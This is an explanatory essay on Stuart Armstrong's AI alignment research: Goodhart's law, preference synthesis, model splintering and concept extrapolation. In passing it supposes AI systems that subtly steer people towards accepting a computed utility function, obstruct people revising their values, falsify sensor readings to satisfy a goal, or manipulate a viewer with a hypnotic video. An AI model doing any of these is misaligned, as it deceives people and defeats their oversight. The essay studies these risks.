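Armstrong argued that AI designers can give an AI their best guess at the right goal, together with everything they know about how that guess might be wrong. The designers' difficulty is in defining the goal, since the AI has no interests apart from it. Employers lack this option because a manager has interests of his own. A company's owners may tie his pay to the share price because they can't easily measure success, but a more complicated target would only give him more ways to misbehave.

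He illustrated this with a robot that crosses a room to reach a flag and loses a point for each turn it takes. If its designers add a penalty for running over a baby, it steers round the baby but crushes any vases in its way. Armstrong would have the robot treat the baby as one example of the things people value. From a few labelled objects, it might estimate that people value one object in six, and value each of those a tenth as much as the baby. If the penalty for the baby is 120 points (an invented figure), crushing an unknown object loses the robot 2 points on average, so it will take up to two extra turns to avoid one.

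People may also underestimate how much they have left out. In Armstrong's example, they first say they value one object in twelve. They raise this to one in nine after some accidents, and settle on one in six after many reminders that they underestimate. In hindsight, they would say one in three. A robot that noticed the pattern could adopt the one-in-three estimate itself, and would then take up to four extra turns.

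*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, a reply to Armstrong, asks why averaging many slightly wrong utility functions should give anything better than another slightly wrong one. The average might withstand more optimisation before it fails, but it could fail just as badly in the end. Even if the true function is among the candidates, an AI might sacrifice it to satisfy the others. Suppose the true function has weight 0.4 and a false one has weight 0.6. If the AI gives a share $s$ of its resources to the true function, and each function's score is equal to its share, the AI maximises

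$$0.4s + 0.6(1 - s),$$

which is largest at $s = 0$. The true function gets nothing. In the worst case, only a weight above one half guarantees it any consideration.

Armstrong replied that this result holds only if the true function is roughly linear in resources. Human values seem to have diminishing returns, since losing the last of something important is much worse than losing some of a surplus. If the true function's score is $\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is its share of resources, the AI maximises $0.4\sqrt{s} + 0.6(1 - s)$. It then devotes a ninth of the resources to the true function, which reaches a third of its highest possible score. This outcome also depends on the functions being on comparable scales. If the false one could score 100 instead of 1, the true one's share would fall to about a hundred-thousandth.

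He developed this into a list of conditions under which people needn't worry unduly about Goodhart's law:

- The AI averages over the candidate functions, instead of maximising only the most probable one.
- The true function is among the candidates, and the AI doesn't give it a lower probability for being complicated.
- The candidates are on comparable scales.
- The AI knows about any diminishing returns.

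It also helps if a compromise between the candidate reward functions is possible. Suppose a robot assigns one reward function a probability of 50.1% and another 49.9%, and each function gives 1 point a turn in its own square and none in the other's. The robot will stay in the first function's square for ever. If a third square scores 0.7 points a turn on the first function and 0.5 on the second, its expected score is about 0.6, so the robot will go there instead.

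Armstrong thought the second condition was the hardest to meet, and the reply to him focuses on it. Guarantees for this kind of reasoning usually assume that one of the candidates is correct, but the world is more complicated than any set of candidates an AI can hold. Armstrong answered that $U_H$ is by definition the output of a construction, so a large enough set must contain it. Even if the set does contain $U_H$, that doesn't show that the construction gives people what they want. An AI with limited computing power might also have to use a much smaller set.

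In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong asks how much an AI could gain just from knowing that the law exists. Let $U$ be the true utility function, $V$ the proxy and $W = U - V$ the difference between them. If positive and negative errors are equally likely, they cancel out and the AI simply maximises $V$. But suppose it also knows that the best policy for the proxy, $\pi_V$, is worse for people than some default policy $\pi_0$. Then $U(\pi_0) > U(\pi_V)$, which rearranges to

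$$W(\pi_0) - W(\pi_V) > V(\pi_V) - V(\pi_0) \geq 0.$$

This excludes many possible errors, and more of them as the AI gets better at maximising the proxy. A commenter objected that the AI could find a different policy that also scored very highly on $V$, and that the inequality gives almost no information about such a policy. Armstrong conceded that one can't get much out of "a single bit of information".

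A critic also pointed out that an AI which hedges indefinitely will spend resources on values that nobody holds. It might even obstruct people trying to settle what they value, since they could then want to change its goal. Armstrong considered some waste acceptable to avoid the greater danger of maximising the wrong function. He treated hedging and synthesis as separate lines of research, and expected to use whichever later looked more promising.

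*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* also recommends thinking about limits on optimisation. One method is quantilisation, in which an AI chooses at random among its better options instead of always taking the one that looks best. In the discussion, Armstrong agreed that it was unclear whether extra information could remove the Goodhart problem completely. Modelling uncertainty is therefore worth doing when constructing $V_H$, but it can't guarantee that maximising $V_H$ is safe.

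### What if the person is cruel, or changes, or says no?

Even an exact $U_H$ would contain the person's faults, and Armstrong accepted that a bigoted or selfish person would have a bigoted or selfish $U_H$. The synthesis corrects preferences that rest on mistakes of fact, such as the belief that trees can think. It would therefore remove a man's wish to punish his neighbour for a theft he wrongly believes she committed, but not a wish to see her suffer for his own enjoyment.

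$U_H$ also records what someone wants at one moment or over a short period. Averaging over a longer period would give momentary urges less weight, but it would leave more time for her values to drift or for others to manipulate them. Many people consider moral growth part of who they are, and an AI that acts on a fixed $U_H$ might prevent it. Armstrong thought the synthesis could allow for some kinds of change. Someone might want to become an anarchist if anarchism turned out to make humanity flourish, and then only her factual beliefs would need to change. People can also agree to move their values towards each other's.

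Armstrong found other kinds of change harder to include. Designers could program her values to become slowly less selfish, but that felt like a cheat to him, because they would already know where her values would end up. Leaving the outcome open would make the AI less efficient at serving her present values, so the designers would have to protect that openness deliberately, and he suspected they would have to build it into the synthesis from the start.

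People may also reject $U_H$ simply because a machine imposed it on them. Armstrong suggested that an AI might subtly steer them towards accepting it. When a commenter asked why, he answered that human preferences are inconsistent, and that if a machine told people their true preferences, they would probably insist on slightly different ones. The commenter warned that anyone who discovered the steering would trust the AI less.

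The commenter's objection seems right. Weakening the dieter's resistance would also remove some of the best evidence about whether $V_H$ is wrong, because her "no" may be a reflex, but it may also mean that the AI has misjudged her. Armstrong had limited the AI to brief hypothetical questions to keep it from shaping the preferences it was measuring, and steering her afterwards would bring back the same danger. Tim Genewein's suggestion to let her help construct $U_H$ avoids this. It also fits Armstrong's observation that people may object more to how they receive the result than to the result itself.

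### Whose preferences count?

The agenda covers one person's utility function and leaves open how to combine the functions of many people. In *Combining individual preference utility functions*, Armstrong starts with the obvious method of weighting each person's function by some measure of intensity and adding them together. He worries that this gives majorities too much power, because many preferences concern how other people live. Suppose three neighbours each want a woman to join their church, with weight 4, and she wants not to, with weight 10. The sum favours joining by 12 to 10.

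One remedy is to remove all preferences about other people. This would protect the woman, but it would also delete the wish for strangers to have human rights, and most preferences about society and culture. Armstrong also proposed removing only anti-altruistic preferences, meaning preferences for other people to suffer. Punishment could still deter crime or satisfy a victim, but the AI would ignore a wish for punishment as abstract justice. He thought people might negotiate such a rule themselves, since they tend to care more about their own lives than about controlling other people's.

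This would deal with the cruel man but not the church. The neighbours may sincerely want what is best for the woman, so their preferences would still be counted and would outweigh hers. Armstrong also admits that anti-altruism is hard to define, because wanting higher status is difficult to distinguish from wanting others to have lower status. If status means a position in a ranking, the two can be the same, because nobody can move up unless somebody else moves down.

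The economist John Harsanyi gave a well-known argument for adding utilities. He proved that if everyone follows expected utility theory and shares the same beliefs, an AI that also follows the theory and prefers whatever everybody prefers must have a utility function that is a weighted sum of theirs. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* questions the assumptions. If a woman can't say whether a career abroad is better than staying near her parents, comparing her gains with a stranger's losses is harder still. The paper also argues that no developer subject to markets and governments has an incentive to build a machine that serves all of humanity impartially, and that attempting it would risk concentrating enormous power.

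### Should an AI follow preferences at all?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* calls a preference a thin concept, because it conveys only that one option is better than another. Health, honesty and beauty are thick concepts, which describe something and evaluate it at once. An assistant that knows only that the dieter preferred soup to a burger on Monday can't tell whether she would like a salad on Tuesday. It needs to know whether she chose the soup because it was healthy, cheap or warm. The paper proposes modelling a decision in three stages, in which people judge the options separately by each of their values, weigh the values against each other where they can, and then act.

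Armstrong's agenda can answer much of this. He looked for preferences inside mental models, which contain concepts such as health, and used webs of connotations to work out what lay behind them. Meta-preferences also let people express reasons for their preferences. But his procedure must eventually put every option on one scale, whereas the paper would let the second stage leave some options unranked.

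Armstrong wanted one scale mainly for stability, but he also argued that agents without a utility function lose value for nothing. The paper argues in response that a person with gaps in her preferences need not lose anything. Suppose the undecided woman has the career abroad with an extra ten pounds a year. She swaps it for a life near her parents, then swaps that for the career without the ten pounds, and ends up worse off. She can prevent this by refusing any option that is worse than one she has already given up. This weakens Armstrong's argument where a person has no preference between two options, though it doesn't help someone whose preferences are circular.

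The paper also warns against carrying preferences from one setting to another. People who readily trade quality against price when buying groceries may refuse to make similar trades about their families. Designers could give an AI a separate reward function for each context, but an AI that adds up its rewards over time would prefer contexts with higher rewards. For example, if it earned 10 points for planning a meal and 3 for discussing a bereavement, it would have a reason to steer the woman towards talking about dinner. One possible solution is for the AI to rank outcomes within each context but have no preference between contexts. The paper acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to engineer this at scale.

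Its alternative to satisfying preferences is to align each AI system with standards for its role, which the people affected should negotiate. A good assistant would admit what it doesn't know about the dieter's values, help her think about hard choices without deciding for her, and leave her free to change. It might refuse to help a man hurt his neighbour. These standards deal directly with cruelty, moral growth and manipulation, all of which are problems for $U_H$.

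But someone still has to define what counts as helping, harming or manipulating in situations nobody foresaw. Armstrong suspected that defining manipulation might require a simplified version of $U_H$. He told the Future of Life Institute that any full solution to alignment would have to solve nearly all the problems in his agenda, directly or indirectly, unless people relied on a single trick or on limited tools. The case for role-specific standards is strongest for those limited tools, because an assistant that plans meals can leave most questions about a good life to its owner, while an AI that largely determined humanity's future could not.

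### How do developers specify values now?

Two of the methods that *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes are now familiar ways to train language models, the systems behind chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers train the chatbot to give answers that this second model scores highly. In constitutional AI, developers write principles, and the model uses them to criticise and revise its own answers, and is then trained on the revisions.

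Human feedback does combine preferences, but much more crudely than Armstrong proposed. The paper reports a proof that the usual way of pooling people's comparisons is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule based on how people rank the options. If two people slightly prefer one answer and a third strongly prefers another, the first answer wins. Armstrong's procedure would have counted how strong each preference was and whether the person endorsed it. The people making the comparisons also usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than saying what they want for themselves. The paper therefore describes both methods as ways of teaching a model the standards for a role.

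A written constitution is closer to one part of Armstrong's agenda, the short list of criteria that designers use to check the finished $U_H$. But constitutional AI uses its principles directly to guide training and has no $U_H$ to check. Neither method searches for partial preferences in a person's mental models, orders her meta-preferences or computes a utility function for her. Their success is therefore little evidence about whether explicit synthesis would work.

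Recent reviews suggest that the field still relies on preferences without examining them closely. A research brief from the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in Munich (IEAI, 2026) states that most AI systems deployed at scale rest on the assumption that matching people's preferences will also match their values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 research papers on value alignment and found that most don't define values and use preferences as a substitute.

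## What is model splintering, and how is it defined?

Before the twentieth century, a stopped heart was a good enough definition of death. In *Concept Extrapolation*, a short primer that Armstrong co-wrote, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) point out that the other signs of death always came with it: the person never responded again, and her brain began to decay. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and restart it, and someone whose heart had stopped could be up and about the next day. A police AI that had learned the old definition would arrest heart-transplant surgeons for killing their patients.

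The heart can also keep beating after the brain has been destroyed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death* recounts how advances in mechanical ventilation in the 1950s allowed the heart and lungs to keep working after a brain injury that would previously have killed. In 1968 a Harvard Medical School committee proposed "irreversible coma", now known as brain death, as a new criterion for death. The same police AI would ignore an attacker who destroyed a victim's brain while a ventilator kept the heart beating. People using the old definition had also never had to choose between two ideas of death that the encyclopedia lists: the irreversible end of an organism's functioning and the irreversible loss of personhood. Medical facts alone don't settle which idea people had meant.

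In 2020 Armstrong named this kind of change model splintering, and claimed that most problems in AI safety seem to be variants of it. In these problems, a designer expresses a good idea for a goal or a safeguard in terms of an imperfect model of the world. The designer or the AI then moves to another imperfect model, where the idea no longer has a clear meaning. *Reward splintering for AI design* explains that most descriptive labels, such as "happiness" or "human being", refer to collections of correlated features (which the 2019 agenda called webs of connotations), and that a label applies less well once those features stop being correlated. If a reward function depends on the label, the reward splinters too. Franklin and colleagues extend the claim about labels to all concepts except those that people can formalise mathematically.

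Moral and political concepts have splintered many times. In a set of slides titled *“Generalised” models*, Armstrong asks his audience to consider a Croatian, communist, Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. This man could see his identity as a single thing, but the wars and politics of the 1990s brought its parts into conflict. "Honour" once covered reputation, chastity, personal integrity and the privileges of rank, and it felt like a single, clear idea to people in honour cultures. Armstrong imagines Homer programming an ancient Greek AI to increase people's honour, or Charles Babbage programming a Victorian one to protect women. In middle-class Victorian England, anyone who knew that a person wore dresses in public could predict whether that person could vote, or own property once married. The same clue now predicts much less. Armstrong expects "happiness" to splinter too, and asks whether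 someone with no continuity of experience could be happy. He thinks this question has no answer yet and that people will have to choose one, although some answers are clearly bad, such as one that counts statues of happy people.

Armstrong also restated his 2019 agenda in these terms. A partial preference belongs to a mental model with few features, and there is usually more than one plausible way to extend it to a richer model, as there was when the toy robot encountered purple objects. He now presented the 2019 synthesis as just one method for handling several plausible extensions, which at least suggested that a machine could handle them. *A possible preference algorithm* adds that a person's preferences about her own future identity can be useful even if she hasn't fully defined them.

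### Models, refinements and refactorings

To say exactly when a concept splinters, Armstrong needed a definition of a model that would fit anything from general relativity to a robot's picture of a conveyor belt. He noticed that all such models let someone who knows some facts deduce others, at least with a certain probability. He therefore defined a model as

$$M = \{F, E, Q\}.$$

Here $F$ is the set of features that the model describes, and $E$ is the set of environments, meaning the combinations of feature values that the model covers. $Q$ is a probability distribution, and $Q(E_1 \mid E_2)$ is the probability that the environment is in $E_1$ given that it is in $E_2$.

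The ideal gas law is a simple example. Its features are the pressure, volume, temperature and amount of a gas, its environments are ordinary conditions, and $Q$ gives any one feature from the other three. Under this definition, a prediction need not be about the future. The definition also doesn't refer to the true state of the universe, because nobody has independent access to it.

The ideal gas law treats all gases alike. The van der Waals equation is more accurate because it accounts for the space a gas's molecules take up, which differs from gas to gas, and for the attraction between them. For one mole of gas in a one-litre flask at 0 °C, the ideal law gives a pressure of 22.4 atmospheres whatever the gas, while the van der Waals equation, with the usual constants, gives about 19.8 for carbon dioxide and 22.9 for helium. If the flask holds 22.4 litres instead, the ideal law gives 1 atmosphere,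 and the van der Waals figures for both gases are within about half a per cent of that.

Armstrong calls this kind of improvement a refinement. A model $M^* = \{F^*, E^*, Q^*\}$ refines $M$ if it covers at least the same environments and is better by some criterion, such as accuracy or simplicity. To match the environments, he uses a map $q$ from a part of $E^*$, written $E^*_0$, onto the whole of $E$. In the gas example $q$ discards the information about which gas is present, so "a litre of nitrogen" and "a litre of oxygen" both become "a litre of gas". The new model can then answer the old model's questions through

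$$Q^*_0(E_1 \mid E_2) = Q^*\bigl(q^{-1}(E_1) \mid q^{-1}(E_2)\bigr),$$

where $q^{-1}(E_1)$ contains every new environment that $q$ sends into $E_1$. For a question about gas in general, this averages the van der Waals predictions over the different gases. $M^*$ is a refinement if $Q^*_0$ is at least as good as $Q$.

A goal has to move to the new model as well. If $R$ is a reward function on $M$, Armstrong calls $R^*$ a refactoring of it when

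$$R^*(e^*) = R(q(e^*)) \quad \text{for every } e^* \in E^*_0.$$

In other words, the new reward function must agree with the old one wherever the old one applied. Suppose a controller earns a point for every minute that a flask's pressure stays below 20 atmospheres. Using the ideal gas law, it would predict that a mole of any gas in a litre flask would exceed the limit. Using the van der Waals equation, it would predict that carbon dioxide would stay just within the limit and helium would exceed it. The change of model alters the controller's predictions but not the meaning of its goal, because pressure is a feature of both models.

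This is why a finer-grained model isn't enough for splintering. One early reader summarised the idea as a coarse environment breaking into several finer ones, as "a litre of gas" does here, but Armstrong defines it by what happens to the rewards and features. In his definition, a refinement splinters a feature if it splinters a reward for that feature having certain values, and it splinters a model if it splinters at least one of the model's features. For example, special relativity splinters the "total rest mass" of Newtonian mechanics. Newton's total is the sum of the masses of the parts, but in relativity the rest mass of a whole system can be larger than that sum, so the single Newtonian quantity becomes two.

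In his AXRP interview, Armstrong says that physical concepts tend to have one clear successor, but gives temperature as an exception. Physicists now define it through the relation between energy and entropy, while neuroscientists can study what happens when someone feels hot. Both ideas come directly from the old observation that "it feels hot today".

### Rules that agree until something new turns up

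Armstrong's main worked example reuses the rubes and bleggs that he borrowed from Yudkowsky for his toy model, but gives them more features. Rubes are red, smooth and cubic, and do not glow. Bleggs are blue, furred and egg-shaped, and glow in the dark. The first model, $M$, includes only colour and texture, and its reward function counts red objects. A refined model, $M_1$, includes all four features.

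"Count the red objects" is an obvious refactoring of the old reward, but "count the smooth objects" is one too. So is any mixture

$$\alpha R_{\text{red}} + \beta R_{\text{smooth}} + \gamma R_{\text{cube}} + \delta R_{\text{dark}}, \quad \text{with } \alpha + \beta + \gamma + \delta = 1.$$

A rube has all four features, so it scores the sum of the weights, which is 1, while a blegg has none and scores 0. Weights can be negative. In one of Armstrong's examples, a robot learns the rule "cube + 0.5 smooth + 0.5 dark − red", which penalises redness, the feature its human teacher was looking at. A rube still scores $1 + 0.5 + 0.5 - 1 = 1$.

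The rules give different results for new objects. Armstrong considers a furred rube, which is red, cubic and dark. The table also includes two objects that a robot could make with paint.

| Reward function | Rube | Blegg | Furred red cube | Rube painted blue | Blegg painted red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count red | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Count smooth | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Equal weights (0.25 each) | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
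| Cube + 0.5 smooth + 0.5 dark − red | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | −1 |

An observer could not tell which rule a robot had learned by watching it sort ordinary rubes and bleggs, however many it sorted. But if the robots are given the paint, one that counts red objects has a reason to paint bleggs red, while one with the last rule can double its score by painting every rube blue. Two robots could also agree about every object in training if one used two of the features and the other used only the remaining two.

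A badly learned rule needn't cause trouble as long as the old correlations hold. Suppose the robot with the last rule can see only that an object is red. Red counts against the object, but the robot's model includes $Q$, from which it can infer that a red object is almost certainly smooth, cubic and dark. It therefore scores the object at 1 and correctly treats it as a rube.

$M_1$ doesn't splinter the reward, because it gives blue cubes and red eggs a probability of zero and all the refactorings agree about everything else. Adding shades of purple would not splinter the reward either if the rubes were all red or reddish-purple and the bleggs all blue or bluish-purple. Splintering starts when the correlations between features fail.

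### What makes a refactoring natural?

It would be far too strict to say that a refinement splinters a reward function whenever two of the function's refactorings differ. For example, a factory might contain a billion rubes, a trillion bleggs and one furred red cube. "Count red" and "count smooth" give different rewards in any environment that contains that cube, so the reward function would splinter even if the cube was extremely unlikely to appear.

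Even an ordinary new rube would splinter it. "Count the red objects, except for that one" agrees with the original reward throughout training, because that rube wasn't there. Keeping the training objects in place for a few extra seconds would have the same effect, because another rule that fits the training data treats those seconds differently. Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue" illustrates the same difficulty. An object is grue if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two descriptions lead to different expectations about emeralds first examined after that date.

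Armstrong responds by considering only natural refactorings. A reward function $R^*$ on the refined model is a natural refactoring of $R$ if it meets three conditions:

1. $R^* \approx R \circ q$ on $E^*_0$, which means that it approximately agrees with the old reward wherever the old one applied.
2. Someone can define $R^*$ simply from $F^*$ and $R$.
3. The features in $F^*$ are themselves simple to define.

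The refinement splinters $R$ if there is no natural refactoring, or if there are at least two, $R^*$ and $R^{*\prime}$, with $R^* \not\approx R^{*\prime}$. In the first case the reward has lost its meaning, and in the second it has acquired too many. Armstrong points out that this definition contains many "weaselly terms", and suggests replacing the yes-or-no test with degrees of naturalness and splintering.

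Whether a model has splintered depends partly on how much error "approximately" allows. In the factory with one furred red cube, counting red objects gives 1,000,000,001 and counting smooth ones gives 1,000,000,000. The results differ by one part in a billion, so if error is measured as a proportion, nothing has splintered. But if the robot can manufacture furred red cubes, it could fill the factory with them and make the difference between the two totals arbitrarily large. The tolerance therefore has to reflect the environments an AI could create as well as those it is likely to encounter.

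"Simply" is harder to define. Armstrong suggests measuring it by program length, but that length depends on the starting features. He notes that a new feature could be a temperature or its difference from a standard temperature, and that the choice matters a lot. A reward for keeping a room close to the standard temperature can be defined using only the difference, while a thermometer reading depends on the temperature itself.

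One reader gave an example in which the exception is correct. The factory manager keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors, and the robot should leave them alone. If the robot's features don't include the display case, its rule has to name two particular objects, which makes it look as contrived as the rules Armstrong wanted to exclude. If "in the display case" is a feature, the rule is short and sensible. The choice of features therefore partly determines which extensions of a goal count as natural.

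The problem with Occam's razor in Armstrong and Mindermann's paper doesn't arise here, because the old reward is known within the old environments. In their theorem the reward function was completely unknown, so a goal and its opposite were about equally simple and fitted the behaviour equally well. Here the opposite of the old reward fails the first condition. Simplicity is needed only to rule out the grue-like rules, not to choose between "red" and "smooth", since the definition is supposed to detect ties between reasonable candidates.

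Naturalness has another awkward property. If one reward function is a refactoring of another, and a third is a refactoring of that, then the third is also a refactoring of the first. Armstrong shows that this chain can break for natural refactorings. Suppose that all the red objects in training are cubes and all the blue ones are eggs, while in the wider world colour and shape vary independently. The AI starts with a model that has only colour, and it can reach a model of the wider world with both features by two routes:

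- It first meets the wider world while it still has only the colour feature. The only simple way to extend its reward is to go on counting red objects. It then learns about shape, and the natural refactoring still counts red objects. Neither step splinters the reward.
- It compares the final model directly with the training model. The original reward might have been counting red objects or counting cubes, and these now disagree about a red egg. The reward has splintered.

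The same could have happened with the definition of death. A machine whose model included only hearts would keep applying the rule "a stopped heart is death" after heart surgery became possible, without detecting any ambiguity, and adding brains to its model later would not make it re-examine the rule. Armstrong therefore recommends comparing each new model directly with the model of the training environment, rather than with the model that immediately preceded it.

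### Why study the move between imperfect models?

The 2019 agenda defined an ideal, $U_H$, which a real AI could only approximate. Many other AI methods also define an ideal and then approximate it. AIXI, for example, is a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every program that could be producing its observations. Researchers ask how close an AI's current model is to the ideal, and how the ideal changes with new evidence. In 2020 Armstrong argued that they were neglecting the move from one imperfect model to the next.

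His main reason was that for morality there is no ideal to approximate. Moral realists hope to discover a correct system and their opponents hope to construct one, but neither side has anything a programmer could implement. People do have a partial list of moral rules of thumb and some sense of what would count as an improvement or a reasonable extension. When they learn that the world doesn't fit their categories, they revise the categories. Armstrong compares the thought experiments philosophers use for this purpose to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make an image classifier go wrong.

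An ideal can also require more than is necessary. There is no need to work out how to treat a race of willing slaves if nobody ever creates one. A sorting robot whose human colleagues remove most of the odd objects doesn't need a complete theory of what a blegg is, only a way to handle the odd objects they miss. But an ideal meant to cover every possible world may still leave out the real one, for instance if the laws of physics turn out to allow some form of time travel.

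Armstrong also argues that an idealised agent can go through a conceptual crisis without noticing it. When AIXI gets evidence for quantum mechanics, it shifts probability from programs that imitate classical physics to programs that imitate quantum physics. It makes the same kind of adjustment after every observation, so nothing in the calculation prompts it to check how this change affects its goals. Armstrong accepts that, with a rich enough set of possibilities, any change of model can be redescribed in retrospect as ordinary updating on evidence. He considers that description misleading because the hard part was working out what to do about a feature that the old model lacked.

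Looking at transitions also separates two problems that require different responses. If a robot is told to put one Lego block on top of another and responds by flipping the first block over, the human knows what she meant and can correct the robot. In other cases the human has never decided what she means, so asking her for more feedback won't be enough. So besides asking what counts as a natural refactoring, Armstrong asks separately what an AI should do when its own reward function splinters and what it should do when the human's splinters too.

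Armstrong is persuasive about where people actually start from, but it is less clear that a series of sensible steps will lead somewhere acceptable. The two routes through the colour and shape example show that each step can look unproblematic even when the sequence contains an implicit choice that nobody deliberately made. Comparing every new model with the training model reduces this danger, but it also gives the training model some of the authority that he wanted to deny to an ideal.

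### Is it the same as going out-of-distribution?

Armstrong introduced model splintering partly to describe out-of-distribution failure, but a commenter on the Alignment Forum thought the connection was weak. The commenter imagined a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs using only pictures of black cats and white dogs. It learns to go by colour, so it mislabels white cats and black dogs. It is clearly out-of-distribution, yet its features and probabilities are the same as before. On this view, splintering occurs when a learning system revises its own model, while a system can go out-of-distribution without any such revision. The commenter allowed that splintering could also be said to have two causes. In most neural networks, however, the set of features never changes, and learning only adjusts the probabilities.

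Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, since a method for dealing with one situation might well apply to the other. The commenter answered that it matters for prevention. Designers might avoid the first problem by improving the environment or helping the system detect unfamiliar situations, and the second by changing how the system learns. The two agreed that the remedies could be much the same once either problem had occurred. The commenter gave the example of switching the agent off, but Armstrong was most interested in what the agent could do for itself while it was still running.

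Armstrong's formal definitions can cover the cat example, because they allow a refinement that keeps the same features and only enlarges the set of environments, such as a move from training data to more varied test data. The old environments contain black cats and white dogs, and the new ones contain cats and dogs of both colours, so the label "cat" now has two natural refactorings, one based on shape and one on colour. Seeing this requires comparing the two sets of pictures, which the classifier does not do. The splintering therefore takes place in an observer's model, and the classifier goes on sorting as before. The commenter was right that the two events are different, even though one formalism describes both.

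Later sources describe the relation between splintering and distribution shift loosely. Franklin and colleagues first call splintering related to distribution shift, then call it a variation of out-of-distribution behaviour. Armstrong told AXRP that there is a continuum, from the question of whether a repainted car is still a car to a change in one's whole picture of reality.

*Beyond the human training distribution* applies the idea to people. It describes an AI that is setting up a company and can predict how everyone's behaviour will change as a result. The cheapest version of the company would employ someone who would use her salary to start making teddies herself. The AI could avoid employing her, at some extra cost. Better predictions wouldn't settle whether it should, because that depends on which side effects people would allow, and they have never had to decide. After hearing Armstrong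 give a talk, the commenter concluded that Armstrong's real interest was in shifts of this kind in human concepts.

It matters, then, whose model is splintering. The commenter had proposed that a reward function should refer only to features that directly represent sensor readings or motor commands, because those features would survive any refinement. That would protect the reward from splintering in the AI's model. But Franklin and colleagues describe an AI whose goal is to minimise carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, as measured by a network of sensors. If the AI learns to falsify the readings, its reward function is still well defined, but the readings no longer match the amount of gas, even though its designers had treated the two as interchangeable.

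Armstrong noticed that he could connect almost every recent post he had read on AI safety to model splintering, and he took this as a reason for caution, since "cure-alls cure nothing". In his sequence of posts *Generalised models*, he developed the formalism with category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies maps between structures. Each model is an object, and the translations between models are the maps. He later told AXRP that the result might also be too general, and that universal properties of this sort are "cheap and easy" in mathematics. In particular, he could easily construct toy worlds in which extending a concept succeeds and others in which it fails.

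The formalism can therefore describe both outcomes, but it can't be used to predict which will occur in a real case. Armstrong's method for making an easy toy world is to build it from the concepts in question and then add approximations, so that the correct extension exists from the start. He thinks most of physics has turned out to be like this. He says human values are clearly not pieces of a single, well-defined utility function, and he considers how far they can be safely extended to be more an experimental question than a theoretical one.

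## What should an AI do when its concepts come apart?

Suppose a company trains an AI by rewarding it when it recognises happy people in videos. At least two goals fit that training well: making people happy, and making videos of happy people. Once the AI can produce its own videos, it can achieve the second goal without achieving the first. An AI that pursued the second goal might fill the universe with such videos.

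Franklin and colleagues define concept extrapolation as extending a concept to a new environment while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. When the concept is a goal, preference or reward function, this is called value extrapolation. In this example, that would mean getting from the videos to the people in them. One reader thought this was Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition under another name. Armstrong replied that Yudkowsky's proposal idealises a person and then adopts whatever values she turns out to have, whereas his own extends features from one model to another. Work on concept extrapolation can therefore begin without a theory of human psychology.

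Armstrong told AXRP that finding the possible readings of an AI's goal may be harder than choosing among them. Most machine-learning systems produce only one reading. If an AI is unsure whether its goal is to make people happy or to make videos of happy people, he considers the problem mostly solved. He expects a system with a good model of the world to find both readings. "Make videos" will always fit the training data best, but "make people happy" should fit nearly as well, and much better than anything about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. He calls this a strong belief that he has not proved.

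### Asking a person

An AI could ask a human, but human answers are slow and expensive, so Armstrong proposed asking only when the reward function splinters. A warning alone doesn't determine what the AI should do next, however. *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs* describes a hypothetical circuit that detects when an AI is confused, and notes that the cause could be a concept breaking down or just a narrow misunderstanding about proteins. It suggests worrying mainly about confusion over safety-critical matters, such as corrections from a supervisor.

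Armstrong told AXRP that people often thought the core of his approach was to have the AI ask humans what they wanted, when this was only a stopgap for current systems. He had explained why in late 2021, in *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?* The post answers a suggestion from Rohin Shah, who had led the 2019 experiments on learning human biases. Shah thought a well-motivated AI might not need to extrapolate values. Such an AI would explain the options and their consequences, then ask people what they wanted. If their answer was likely to depend on the wording, it would ask them how they wanted the question put.

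Armstrong replied that an AI must already know a good deal about what people value to know when to ask. "Shall I move six centimetres to the right?" is usually a pointless question, but it matters a lot if a cat is trapped between the robot and the wall. An AI motivated only to obey a rule about feedback might also fill the universe with pseudo-humans who give it feedback for ever.

A commenter objected that Alice can help Bob perfectly well without knowing how his preferences would extend to every situation, and that she could probably help an alien too, making mistakes but not catastrophic ones. Armstrong doubted this would hold for a sufficiently strange alien, because Alice would read human assumptions into everything it did. The commenter answered that she would first learn how the alien's mind worked, and act cautiously until she had. This seems right but incomplete. Armstrong agreed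 that an AI doesn't need to know all human values in advance, but Alice can be cautious only if she has some idea of what would harm an alien.

Steven Byrnes suggested instead that an AI should act only in ways people would find acceptable and otherwise do nothing. Armstrong objected with the example of an ordinary-looking video whose colour scheme hypnotises the one person watching it. A defender of the proposal replied that it would have the AI compare its whole plan, as the AI itself understood it, with a learned concept of being helpful and following norms, rather than try to impress an observer. That would catch the hypnosis, but the AI would have to extrapolate "helpful" sensibly to plans no human could have devised.

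### Acting on several readings at once

If nobody can say which reading of a concept is right, the AI can look for actions that do acceptably well on every plausible reading. Methods such as quantilisation have an adjustable level of caution, but Armstrong argued that they give little guidance about where to set it. He would have an AI become conservative when its reward function splinters, and very conservative when it splinters a lot.

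He compared this with inverse reward design, an existing method in which an AI treats the reward it received in training as evidence about the reward its designers really meant. The AI considers every reward function that could have produced the training signal and maximises the lowest score that any of them gives. For example, the sorting robot might have learned either "count red" or "count smooth". If in an hour it can make 6 ordinary rubes or 14 furred red cubes, the rubes score 6 on both rules, while the furred cubes score 14 on "count red" and 0 on "count smooth". The furred cubes have the higher average, 7, but inverse reward design chooses the rubes because their lowest score is higher.

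Armstrong described his own version as almost the same. The main difference is that he thinks of the reward function as known and the features it refers to as uncertain, which gives the AI a definite point at which to become careful. In both versions, taking the minimum means that one absurd reading can block everything. If the list included "any object made after today scores −100", the robot would stop work. The method therefore depends on the earlier requirement that readings be natural.

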